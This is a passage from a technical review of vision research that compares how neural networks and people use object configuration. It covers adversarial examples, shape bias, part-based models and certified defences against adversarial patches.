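CSS was the better predictor in every case, and the differences were statistically significant. But the test treated the 86 models as independent, when many are closely related. Eight are versions of DINOv2, and ten are versions of ResNet-50 from one study of adversarial training. The effective number of models is therefore smaller than 86, which makes the reported p-values too low.

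The choice of models also put shape bias at a disadvantage. Eighteen of them used repainted training, adversarial training or sparsity, which all raise shape bias but do little for CSS. If these methods don't also improve the other four measures, including so many of these models will weaken the correlation between shape bias and those measures. A different set of models could give a smaller gap.

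The correlations also do not show that using configuration makes a model resist noise. The models with the highest CSS tend to be large transformers trained on far more images than ResNet-50, and those advantages could improve both scores. To test the causal claim, researchers would have to raise CSS while keeping model size and training data fixed, perhaps by changing only the position code, and then check whether noise robustness also improved. None of the four measures involves adversarial examples, so these results do not test the adversarial half of the claim about fragility.

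### Networks trained on faces

The arrangement of parts is useful for recognising faces, because every face has the same parts in roughly the same places. Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, tested two convolutional networks trained to identify people. One was an Inception network, which applies filters of several sizes in parallel, and the other was a ResNet.

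They edited frontal photographs of 48 women. To change configuration, they moved the eyes closer together or farther apart, or the mouth up or down. To change features, they replaced the eyes or mouth with another woman's. They then compared opposite versions of the same face, such as one with close-set eyes and one with wide-set eyes. They measured the difference as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the network's two descriptions, which is 0 for identical descriptions and grows as they diverge.

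Both networks responded to both kinds of change, but more strongly to changes of configuration. Despite their different designs, the networks gave similar results for which pairs of pictures differed most (r = 0.92).

However, moving the features had altered the pixels more than replacing them had, so Strehle and colleagues compared the distances between the networks' descriptions with the distances between the raw images. The two were about the same for replaced features, but for moved features the distance between descriptions was much larger than the distance between images. The networks seem to amplify differences in spacing, although pixel distance is a crude baseline for how noticeable an edit is.

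This is good evidence that convolutional networks can represent spacing, but it doesn't show that they process faces holistically. Maurer, Le Grand and Mondloch called spacing second-order relations, and a network could detect it without binding the features into one whole. Because all the photographs were frontal views, a network might even detect the mouth's height in the picture without relating it to the nose. Stretching the area around the eyes also changes local shape. A version of the composite-face test would be closer to the human evidence for holistic perception.

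Strehle and colleagues attribute the contrast with object recognition to what the training rewards. A network trained to name objects must give every chair the same label, so it should mostly ignore differences in the spacing of the parts. Identifying people, however, requires telling apart faces that may differ in little besides that spacing. Many face networks begin as object networks and are then trained further on faces, so the same design can end up with quite different sensitivity to configuration depending on its training.

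## Whether local features explain adversarial examples

Changes that people barely notice can make an ordinary image classifier fail almost completely. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, used such changes to cut the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 76% to 0.4%. The argument that blames local features for this has four steps:

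1. A network reaches its answer by adding up many weak local cues.
2. Small changes to the pixels can reverse those cues.
3. The overall form of the object survives such changes.
4. A network that relied on overall form would therefore be hard to fool.

A network that uses a cat's outline has to measure it from the pixels, and changing every pixel by 4 steps out of 255 can change that measurement even though the outline looks the same to a person. How much the measurement changes depends on the calculation, which is easiest to follow in a linear model.

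### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a model that multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

S = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

To lower the score as much as possible, an attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by ε and raises every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each of these changes lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the total is

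change in S = ε × m × n

A colour image 224 pixels square has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Suppose the inputs run from 0 to 1, the average weight size is 0.001, and the attacker can change each input by 4/255. The attacker can then move the score by 0.0157 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 2.4. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a cat, this is enough to lower the model's probability for "cat" from 77% to 23%.

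Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because its positive and negative changes mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, the typical change is ε × m × √n ≈ 0.006, nearly 400 times smaller than the change from the attack. A model can therefore classify visibly noisy images correctly and still fail on an attack too small to see.

This calculation doesn't depend on where the weights are. The score would still move by 2.4 if they formed a template of a whole cat. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a model of this kind on handwritten 3s and 7s. It had one weight for each pixel, so it compared the entire digit with a single template. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by a quarter of the range from black to white. That is a much larger change than attacks on photographs need, partly because these pictures have only 784 pixels, but people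 can still read the digits. So a model can be vulnerable without relying on small local features.

Someone who blames local features could fairly object that the weighted sum of pixels in the digit experiment is a poor stand-in for global form. Each pixel contributes separately, much as each patch does in a BagNet, whereas recognising a configuration requires terms that depend on several parts at once. But such terms don't automatically protect a model. Suppose a model multiplies its evidence for an ear by its evidence for an eye below the ear, and each is 2. The product and the sum are both 4. If an attack halves both pieces of evidence, the sum falls to 2 and the product falls to 1.

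Changing how a model uses the whole image can make it somewhat more robust to adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose score for a category falls as the image gets further from a stored template. One attack produced an error rate of 99.9% in a simple linear classifier of all ten digits and 55.4% in the RBF network. The linear classifier's average confidence in its wrong answers was 79.3%, compared with 1.2% for the RBF network. Both models take in the entire digit, so the size of their features can't explain the difference.

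*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes that the linear explanation of adversarial examples extends to deep networks, which are not linear. It examined how networks behave along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. Networks built from ReLU units are exactly linear within small regions of image space, but they bend where those regions meet. The line toward the adversarial image crossed more of these bends than lines in random directions did, and the paper takes this as a refutation of the linear explanation.

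It does show that the network is not a single linear function between the original image and the altered one. But the adding-up argument requires only that most of the small changes keep pushing the score in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues found signs that they do. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both got an adversarial digit wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 85% of the time. Even if the network's nonlinearity does matter, that is no reason to attribute adversarial examples to local features in particular.

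### Faint evidence and small features

The linear model also shows what is right about the intuition that outlines are hard to attack. Suppose all the weights have size m, and that each input supports the correct answer by an average amount c. The score is then m × n × c, and the attack can reduce it by m × n × ε. The answer flips when

ε > c

The number of inputs cancels out, leaving c, the average strength of the evidence per input. If a black cat on snow gives c = 0.3, the attacker has to change each input by about 77 steps out of 255, which anyone would notice. If the evidence is the faint grain of the cat's fur and c = 0.01, 3 steps are enough.

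Outlines often have more contrast than fur, so relying on them may well make a model harder to fool. But a zebra's stripes are a texture with as much contrast as most outlines. An outline can also be weak evidence when the classes being compared have similar shapes. A cat and a fox share most of their silhouette, so a template that tells them apart has to use the few places where they differ.

This reasoning applies to attacks that change every pixel slightly. The size of a model's features matters more directly for adversarial patches, which can change the pixels in one small region by any amount.

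### Features that predict the label but are easy to reverse

Goodfellow and colleagues' account explains how a small change can have a large effect, but not why networks come to depend on faint evidence in the first place. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that they do so because faint evidence is useful. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

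E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but not once an attacker has altered the image. For example, a feature might favour the correct label by 0.5 on average, but if an attacker can lower that value by 0.8, the feature then favours the wrong label by 0.3.

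To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong:

1. They took a training photograph, such as one of a dog, and picked a target category, such as "cat".
2. They changed the photograph slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. To a person it still showed a dog.
3. They labelled the altered photograph "cat".
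4. They trained a new network only on photographs altered and relabelled in this way, and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

They did this with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and with Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad ones.

| Training labels | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
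| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed swap of categories | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | 11% |

The fixed swap gives the most convincing result. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learned from what people can see would call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The actual network did far better than guessing, so it must have learned something about real cats from the tiny changes to the training images. The result for random targets is slightly less convincing because a small part of the accuracy could come from robust features that leaked into the altered images, according to an analysis by Gabriel Goh that Ilyas and colleagues mention.

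In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made training images that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was fairly accurate even under attack. When the images kept an ordinary network's features instead, the new network had almost no resistance. Resistance to attack therefore depends heavily on the features available in the training data, whatever the training method.

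Neither experiment shows that useful non-robust features cause every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't exploit these features, and that a new network can't learn to classify from them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that usefulness under one way of training doesn't establish that a feature is truly useful, and proposes measuring usefulness across several.

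### Whether "non-robust" means "local"

It is tempting to read these results as support for the argument about local features, with "non-robust" as another word for "local". But the definition refers only to what a small change can do to a feature, and says nothing about how much of the image the feature covers. All four combinations are possible:

| | Fits in a small patch | Spans the object or image |
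|---|---|---|
| Strong | a zebra's stripes | a black cat's silhouette on snow |
| Faint | the fine grain of fur | a slight change in brightness from top to bottom |

Features in the bottom row would be easy to reverse and features in the top row hard to reverse, whichever column they are in.

Ilyas and colleagues did not measure the size of the features their networks learned. Local and global features are hard to distinguish on CIFAR-10, because the photographs are 32 pixels wide and a single patch of the largest BagNet would cover a whole photograph. A better test would train BagNets with different patch sizes on the relabelled ImageNet photographs. If a BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches learned nearly as much from them as a ResNet-50, the useful non-robust features would be mostly local.

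Some of the features may also be meaningful to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that the changes an attack makes to an image contain features people can identify. These appeared both in attacks meant to produce a particular wrong category and in attacks meant only to cause an error.

### The level of detail that networks use

People and networks may also differ in the fineness of the detail they use. Spatial frequency measures fineness as the number of light-dark cycles that fit across an image. The grain of an animal's fur has a high frequency, and gradual shading across its body has a low one. An octave is a doubling of frequency.

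Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, tested 14 people and 76 networks with critical band masking. They converted ImageNet photographs to greyscale, reduced the contrast to 20%, and added noise confined to one of seven octave-wide spatial-frequency bands. For each band, they measured how much noise reduced accuracy to 50% when choosing among 16 categories. If a little noise in a band is enough, the person or network depends on that band. They then fitted a bell curve to the seven results and measured its width at half its height.

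People's curve was 1.00 octave wide, about the same as earlier studies found for letters and simple gratings. The networks' curves ranged from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Subramanian and colleagues summarise this as two to four times the human width, although the widest curve is nearly six times as wide. The width of that curve is the least certain, because the centres of the seven bands span only six octaves.

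This seems to fit the argument about local features only in part. The networks are sensitive to fine detail that people ignore, and earlier work that Subramanian and colleagues cite found most of the power of adversarial changes at high frequencies. But the networks' bands also extend further toward coarse patterns. A 33-pixel patch of a 224-pixel image can't hold one full cycle of a pattern with fewer than about seven cycles across the image, so sensitivity to noise at those frequencies suggests that networks use some large-scale information that people don't need.

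Results from adversarially trained networks are a bigger problem for this explanation. Subramanian and colleagues compared versions of ResNet-50 trained on adversarial changes of increasing size. As resistance to attack increased, the band became wider and moved further from the human width. Despite this trend, they suggest that networks with narrower bands might be more robust.

The width, centre and height of the curve together accounted for 66% of the variation in these networks' accuracy under attack, but with only ten training strengths, three unrelated measurements would account for about a third of it by chance. Across all 76 networks, the same three properties accounted for 51% of the variation in shape bias, and networks with narrower bands tended to have a stronger shape bias. The adversarially trained networks, however, combined wide bands with resistance to attack. These two patterns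 are hard to reconcile with a single account in which human-like vision makes a network robust.

### What adversarial training changes

If networks become harder to fool by learning to use overall form, adversarial training should make them use it more. Chen and colleagues compared three convolutional networks with their adversarially trained versions. They tested both versions of each network only on altered photographs whose originals both had classified correctly.

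| | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 57% → 40% | 70% → 44% | 76% → 58% |
| Accuracy under attack | 0.2% → 22% | 0.1% → 31% | 0.4% → 36% |
| Shape bias | 26% → 65% | 25% → 66% | 22% → 70% |
| Accuracy on shuffled squares | 35% → 17% | 50% → 31% | 58% → 34% |
| Accuracy on silhouettes | 8% → 9% | 10% → 24% | 4% → 22% |

In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second for adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks classified cue-conflict images by shape much more often, lost more accuracy when the squares of a photograph were shuffled, and did better on silhouettes. Chen and colleagues conclude that these networks rely heavily on shape. The lower scores on shuffled squares could partly be because the networks are weaker and lose accuracy with any alteration, but then they should not have done better on silhouettes.

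The results are less uniform on photographs repainted in random styles. GoogLeNet's accuracy on these fell from 13.7% to 12.5% with adversarial training, although Chen and colleagues write that the adversarially trained networks consistently did better on images without their normal texture.

Chen and colleagues examined the inside of the networks, and their results suggest a simpler cause than a new ability to recognise form. In AlexNet's first layer, adversarial training produced smoother filters, which blocked pixel-level noise before it reached later layers. Averaged over all layers, a measure of roughness fell from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet, though it rose slightly in ResNet-50. They also found that the inner units of the adversarially trained networks had no strong preference for shape or texture, and that most had become detectors of simple patterns and colours.

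Such filtering would weaken the texture in a cue-conflict image and remove much of what an attacker uses. It could therefore increase both shape bias and resistance to attack without either causing the other.

Newer measures support this reading. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, adversarially trained networks shifted clearly towards shape on the cue-conflict images (p = 0.00005) but not detectably on REFINED-BIAS (p = 0.49). REFINED-BIAS can miss a change in whether a network follows shape or texture when the two conflict, but the networks' shape sensitivity did not improve much. In Doshi and colleagues' tests, the CSS of adversarially trained networks also improved little.

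Adversarial training can therefore make a network much harder to fool without making it better at using the arrangement of parts, so using that arrangement isn't necessary for that kind of robustness. The ViT-B/16 models that use absolute and rotary position codes differ widely in CSS, so attacking them would help to show whether it is sufficient.

### How adversarial changes affect people

The argument also relies on the assumption that people, who recognise objects mainly by form, are immune to adversarial changes. People are far more resistant than networks, but several experiments have found that these changes do affect them.

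Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. In one experiment, both versions might show an omelette, one altered to push networks towards classifying it as a cat and the other towards some other category. Participants were asked which looked more like a cat. When the alterations changed each colour value by at most 2 steps out of 255, participants picked the version altered towards the category in question 52% of the time, slightly but reliably above the 50% expected from guessing. A network not used to design the changes picked it 85% of the time.

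The oddness of the question doesn't explain the result, because participants saw the same pair with both questions and their choices shifted with the question. When they classified single altered images, they made few errors, even with changes of up to 16 steps. The changes therefore influence people's choices when they have no other basis for choosing, but don't make them see an omelette as a cat.

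Veerabadran and colleagues also compared image changes designed with a convolutional model and with an attention-based model. When participants chose directly between the two, they tended to find the attention model's images more like the target category. That model had a slightly higher shape bias (47% against 42%), and Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that reliance on shape brings a model closer to human perception, but two models are too few to establish this. The attention model's changes also contained more edges, and participants' choices correlated weakly with the strength of those edges (0.16), so local contours could have influenced the choices.

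Larger changes to an image can strongly affect how people categorize it if they are generated using an adversarially trained network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs using either an ordinary ResNet-50 or adversarially trained versions of it. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories. At the largest size of change, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original photograph's category when the changes came from an adversarially trained network. Changes of the same size from the ordinary network had very little effect.

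The attack could also steer people towards a chosen category. Participants gave the intended answer 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a photograph of the intended category, within the same limit, didn't work.

Gaziv and colleagues limited the total change to an image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, rather than the change to each pixel. Their largest limit was 30. Spread evenly over 150,528 input values that run from 0 to 1, this changes each value by about 20 steps out of 255, several times the 4 or 8 steps usual in tests of networks. People made as many errors as a comparable adversarially trained network only when the change was roughly twice as large.

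These people may not have been fooled in the way networks are. If a change adds something like a frog's eye and mouth to a picture of a dog, the picture may really have become ambiguous. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) argues that hard images, ambiguous images and visual illusions shouldn't count as adversarial examples for people. It also points out that the usual attacks can't be used on people, because we can't measure how a person's visual response would change with each pixel. This lack of access may explain some of people's apparent advantage over networks.

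Researchers also disagree about how much people and networks agree on images designed to fool networks. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could often anticipate a network's wrong label, even for pictures that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that the agreement was weak and varied a lot between participants and images. Agreement dropped to near chance once the experimenters controlled which images and answer options people saw, and the remaining agreement looked like educated guessing from features such as colour. Veerabadran and colleagues' pairs avoid some of these problems, because the two images in each pair come from the same photograph and differ only slightly.

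### How robust current classifiers are

RobustBench is the usual leaderboard for resistance to attack. It tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the RobustBench results with the accuracy of ordinary models. The best of the 30 ImageNet models classifies 78.8% of unaltered images correctly, and 62.1% when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. The averages are 73.1% and 46.7%. The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

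These models' resistance comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. On average, they score 8.5 points below conventionally trained models with the same or a similar design. The best one is 12.2 points behind the most accurate conventionally trained model, which scores 91.0%.

The figures for four leading models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) don't show designs that easily combine distant parts of an image doing much better than convolutional ones. One might expect such an advantage if global form were the key to robustness.

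| Model | Type | Parameters | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | convolutional | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | transformer | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The two large models have similar results even though one is convolutional, and both do much better than the smaller transformer. Size seems to matter more than architecture here, although ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule than the others.

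Reznik and colleagues used these four models to test whether robust networks sort images into categories as people do. For each pair of models, they searched for image generator inputs that produced pictures the two models confidently put in different categories, such as "lion" and "race car". This gave 1,008 pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two categories, with ten judging each picture.

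Each model matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants predicted them 85% to 87% of the time. The models' average had to be close to 50%, because the two models in a pair always disagreed and exactly one of them matched the category a person chose. The experiment could still have revealed a model that matched people's choices in most of its disagreements with other models, but it found none.

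The results for 17 other robust models are more informative, because Reznik and colleagues did not use those models to make the pictures. These models agreed with individual participants 67% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81% of the time. The models that were more resistant to attack did not agree with people significantly more often, but all 17 came from the upper part of the leaderboard, which makes a relationship between resistance and agreement harder to detect.

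The experiment doesn't show whether people and models differed over texture, local shape or configuration, since the pictures vary in all three at once. Reznik and colleagues suggest a more general reason for the mismatch. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer the same when the pixels of a training photograph change by up to a few brightness steps. It doesn't directly teach the network where one category should end and another begin in the much larger space of images outside that range.

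## Models that recognise labelled parts, and defences built on small patches

Researchers use the term "part-based" for two different kinds of model. A BagNet relies on whatever fragments predict the label, such as an angler's fingers for the label "tench". An explicit part model learns to find named parts, such as a head, a torso and legs, and classifies the object from them. People who blame local features for adversarial examples have the first kind in mind, and some researchers propose the second kind as a defence.

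### From parts to a category

Explicit part models start with segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a part or to the background. Training them requires images with the parts outlined. In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022) fed the output of a segmentation network into a tiny classifier that never receives the original image. They hoped this would make the model rely more on global shape and less on fine texture.

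They mainly used two ways of summarising the part maps for the classifier. One shrinks each part's map to a 4-by-4 grid, which keeps the part's rough position and size. The other reduces each part to five numbers: a score for its presence, two coordinates for its centre, and its height and width. The segmenter and the classifier learn together by minimising

L = (1 − c) × L_category + c × L_parts

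Here L_category penalises wrong categories, L_parts penalises pixels assigned to the wrong part, and c sets the balance between them.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, took their inspiration from Biederman's theory and added explicit rules about how parts connect. Their model, ROCK, works as follows:

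1. A network assigns each pixel to a part of a particular category, such as "bird head" or "cat torso", or to the background.
2. For each category, the program keeps the largest connected region of each part and discards the rest.
3. It checks which parts touch. A bird's torso, for example, should touch its head and its legs.
4. Each rule r that holds contributes P_r, the network's total confidence over the pixels of the two parts. The program weights this by N_r, the number of times the link occurs in the training images, and calculates the category's score:

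S_c = Σ (N_r × P_r, for rules that hold) / Σ (N_r, for all the category's rules)

The category with the highest score is the answer.

These rules capture only a little of an object's configuration. A head on the wrong end of a torso still touches the torso. The handle touches the cylinder in both Biederman's mug and his bucket, so the rules alone could not tell them apart.

In both designs, the segmenter also does most of the classifying, because the parts belong to particular categories. Labelling some pixels "bird head", for example, already identifies the object as a bird. An attacker can therefore change the answer without disturbing the outlines of the parts. Sitawarin and colleagues observed that after successful attacks on their own model, the parts mostly kept their shapes, but the segmenter assigned them to a different category.

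### How much the parts contribute

Sitawarin and colleagues compared their models with a ResNet-50 of about the same size. Their main dataset contained 24,095 ImageNet photographs in 11 broad groups, such as quadrupeds and reptiles. They attacked the models with AutoAttack, which could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Each cell below gives accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under attack.

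| Training | ResNet-50 | Part model, 4-by-4 grid | Part model, five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9%, 0% | 95.2%, 0% | 95.4%, 0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 74.7%, 37.7% | 85.6%, 39.4% | 86.5%, 39.2% |
| TRADES, at similar ordinary accuracy | 90.6%, 7.7% | 90.9%, 19.8% | 90.8%, 24.1% |

Recognising parts gave no protection without adversarial training. With standard adversarial training, the part models were much more accurate on unaltered images but less than two points better under attack.

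TRADES is a version of adversarial training with an adjustable setting that trades ordinary accuracy against resistance to attack. The part models' advantage under attack was 12 to 16 points at about 91% ordinary accuracy, but smaller at other settings. For example, when the ResNet-50 and the grid model both scored 83.4% on unaltered images, they scored 31.2% and 38.0% under attack. The advantage was also large on two other datasets. Part models trained with TRADES scored about 63% under attack at telling people from vehicles in street scenes, compared with 52.5% for the ResNet-50. On five categories from the PASCAL photograph collection, they scored about 30%, compared with 12.6%.

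To find out what the part labels contributed, Sitawarin and colleagues trained the same grid model with less information. All the models in this table had standard adversarial training on the 11 groups.

| Model and labels | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, categories only | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Part model, categories only | 76.9% | 39.6% |
| Part model, outlines of whole objects | 83.5% | 39.2% |
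| Part model, outlines of parts | 85.6% | 39.4% |

The design alone, without part labels, produced all of the small gain under attack. Adding the labels then raised accuracy on unaltered images by almost 9 points, and outlines of whole objects provided three quarters of that increase. The labels may still help robustness, because training can trade ordinary accuracy for resistance to attack. They may well explain the larger advantage under TRADES, but the comparison covers only standard adversarial training.

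The arrangement of the parts seems to have contributed nothing at the classification stage. When the researchers shrank each part's map to a single number, which removes all position information, the model scored 83.9% on unaltered images and 39.9% under attack. Its scores were identical with a 4-by-4 grid and the same training settings. The segmenter may still use arrangement to decide which pixels belong to a head, since its units have large receptive fields.

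The part models relied somewhat less on texture. With ordinary training, they correctly classified about 45% of photographs repainted in other styles, compared with 41% for the ResNet-50. But they had no resistance to attack when trained this way, so relying somewhat less on texture didn't protect them.

### What ROCK's rules add

ROCK gives better evidence that checking how parts connect helps. Li, Wang and colleagues tested it on ten categories from PASCAL and 125 from ImageNet, and removed its components one at a time. The table shows results without adversarial training, under an attack that could change each colour value by only 1 step out of 255.

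| Model | PASCAL, unaltered | PASCAL, attacked | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same backbone, categories only | 80.0% | 5.4% | 66.3% | 5.4% |
| Outlines of whole objects | 82.2% | 14.4% | 66.0% | 6.0% |
| Outlines of parts, no rules | 84.8% | 19.4% | 69.8% | 8.8% |
| Parts and rules, unweighted | 81.1% | 27.5% | 66.5% | 10.7% |
| Full ROCK | 80.7% | 28.2% | 66.7% | 10.7% |

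The rules raised scores under attack by 8 points on PASCAL and 2 on ImageNet, but lowered scores on unaltered images by 3 to 4 points. Much of the remaining gain on PASCAL came from outlining whole objects, which requires no knowledge of parts.

The gain from the rules is also the hardest to trust. Two parts either touch or don't, so an attacker can't calculate how a slight change to a pixel would affect the check. A model with such a step can look robust simply because the usual attacks depend on that calculation. To address this problem, Li, Wang and colleagues designed five attacks on the rest of the model. One was meant to make the segmenter output another image's parts, and another targeted the confidence scores without accounting for the rules.

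They also used attacks that need only the model's outputs. Under one of them, ROCK still classified 52% of PASCAL images correctly when each colour value could change by 8 steps. But their gradient-based attacks had cut its accuracy to 8.6% with changes of only 2 steps, so the output-only attack was too weak to settle the question. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, warn that ROCK's rule-checking step may have led to an overestimate of its robustness. Xiao Li is the first author of both papers.

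ROCK remained more accurate under attack than an ordinary ResNet-50 when both were adversarially trained, but the margin depended on the training method. After standard adversarial training, the ResNet-50 reached 10.5% accuracy and ROCK 11.8% on the 125 ImageNet categories, under AutoAttack with changes of up to 8 steps. With the strongest training method, they reached 11.5% and 17.3%.

### Part labels for all of ImageNet

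Li, Liu and colleagues then tested part labels on all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours outlining parts, and the finished dataset has 100 labelled images per category. The researchers trained a segmentation network on these images and used it to label the rest of ImageNet's training set.

While their new model trains, extra layers try to predict the part maps from a ResNet-50's internal features at three levels of detail, which encourages the network to represent parts. The researchers then remove these layers, leaving an ordinary classifier that no longer predicts part maps. For comparison, they also built a larger two-stage model that classifies from the part maps. All the models below had adversarial training with changes of up to 4 steps.

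| Model and labels | Unaltered images | 4-step attack | 8-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, categories only | 67.1% | 38.1% | 12.6% |
| Extra layers, hand-made part labels only | 65.5% | 33.0% | 9.4% |
| Extra layers, hand-made and automatic labels | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| Two-stage model | 67.3% | 38.7% | 13.0% |

The best part-supervised model beat the equivalent ordinary one by about one point. With 10,000 test images, each figure under the 4-step attack has a margin of error of about one point, although testing both models on the same images makes the comparison more precise. The gains were a little larger against other kinds of attack. Averaged over four attacks, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 20.8%. The researchers' improved training recipe had already produced a larger gain, from 17.1% for the best earlier ResNet-50 to 19.3%.

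The two-stage model, which classified images from explicit part maps, was no more accurate than a model that discarded the maps after training, even though it had more than twice as many parameters. Training with only the hand-made labels reduced accuracy. Li, Liu and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to the roughly 8% of training images that had them. The automatic labels came from a larger network, so some of the gain may come from what that network had learned.

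Part labels may help simply because they are more detailed than category labels. *Feature Averaging* (2024) reports theory and experiments in which finer labels improve robustness, and relates this to results from part models. Sitawarin and colleagues' dataset would allow a direct test, because its 11 groups combine 158 ImageNet categories. If a ResNet-50 trained on the 158 original labels and scored on the 11 groups did as well as the part models, the benefit would have little to do with parts.

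### Capsule networks

Capsule networks are designed to learn parts and their spatial relations without part labels. In the usual design, each group of units, called a capsule, produces a vector that represents both whether something is present and its pose, such as its position and angle. Capsules for a nose and a mouth each use their vectors to predict the pose of the whole face. If the predictions agree, the network strengthens its evidence for a face, so a misplaced mouth should weaken that evidence.

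Capsule networks check configuration in more detail than ROCK's rules do, but this has not made them harder to fool. Li, Wang and colleagues cite Michels and colleagues (2019) and Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) as showing that capsule networks are no more robust to adversarial attacks than conventional ones. They add that capsule networks are hard to extend to datasets as large as ImageNet. An attacker who can alter the vectors for the nose and mouth can also alter the predictions that have to agree.

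### How small windows limit an adversarial patch

A model that uses only small regions has an advantage against adversarial patches, which an attacker can print as stickers. The attacker can change the pixels under the patch by any amount, but the rest of the image stays the same.

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) reports that a patch covering 3% of the pixels made ResNet-50 misclassify 99.9% of ImageNet images. The network's last units have such large receptive fields that a small patch lies inside most of them. The patch also produces extremely strong evidence for a wrong category, which can dominate the average of the units' outputs.

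A small receptive field solves only the first of these problems. A BagNet averages the evidence from its windows, and a single window can contribute an arbitrarily large value. A reliable defence therefore also has to limit each window's contribution.

Suppose a model uses windows 17 pixels wide, spaced 8 pixels apart, on an image 224 pixels wide. It has 26 windows along each side, or 676 in total. For a patch of width p, windows of width r and spacing s, the greatest number of windows that the patch can touch along each side is

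⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. A 32-pixel patch covers 2% of the image and gives (32 + 17 − 1) / 8 = 6, so it touches at most 6 × 6 = 36 windows.

Now suppose that each window's evidence for each category must lie between 0 and 1. In the 36 affected windows, the attacker can at worst lower the evidence for "cat" from 1 to 0 and raise the evidence for "dog" from 0 to 1. The average lead of "cat" over "dog" therefore falls by at most

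2 × 36 / 676 ≈ 0.107

If "cat" averages 0.40 and every other category averages 0.25 or less, no 32-pixel patch can change the answer, whatever it looks like and wherever it goes. The guarantee gets harder to achieve as the windows get wider:

| Window width | Windows in the image | Most windows a 32-pixel patch can touch | Lead that guarantees the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 729 | 25 | 0.069 |
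| 17 pixels | 676 | 36 | 0.107 |
| 33 pixels | 576 | 64 | 0.223 |

Narrow windows limit the attacker more, but they also make objects harder to recognise, so the top class is less likely to have a large lead over the others. The guarantee doesn't apply to faint changes across the whole image, because those affect every window.

### Certified accuracy and its cost

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the model's answer on a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. Researchers became interested in proofs because earlier defences kept failing. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) showed that attackers who knew how a defence worked could easily break most methods that tried to clean up the image before classifying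 it, and proposed the first certified defence against patches.

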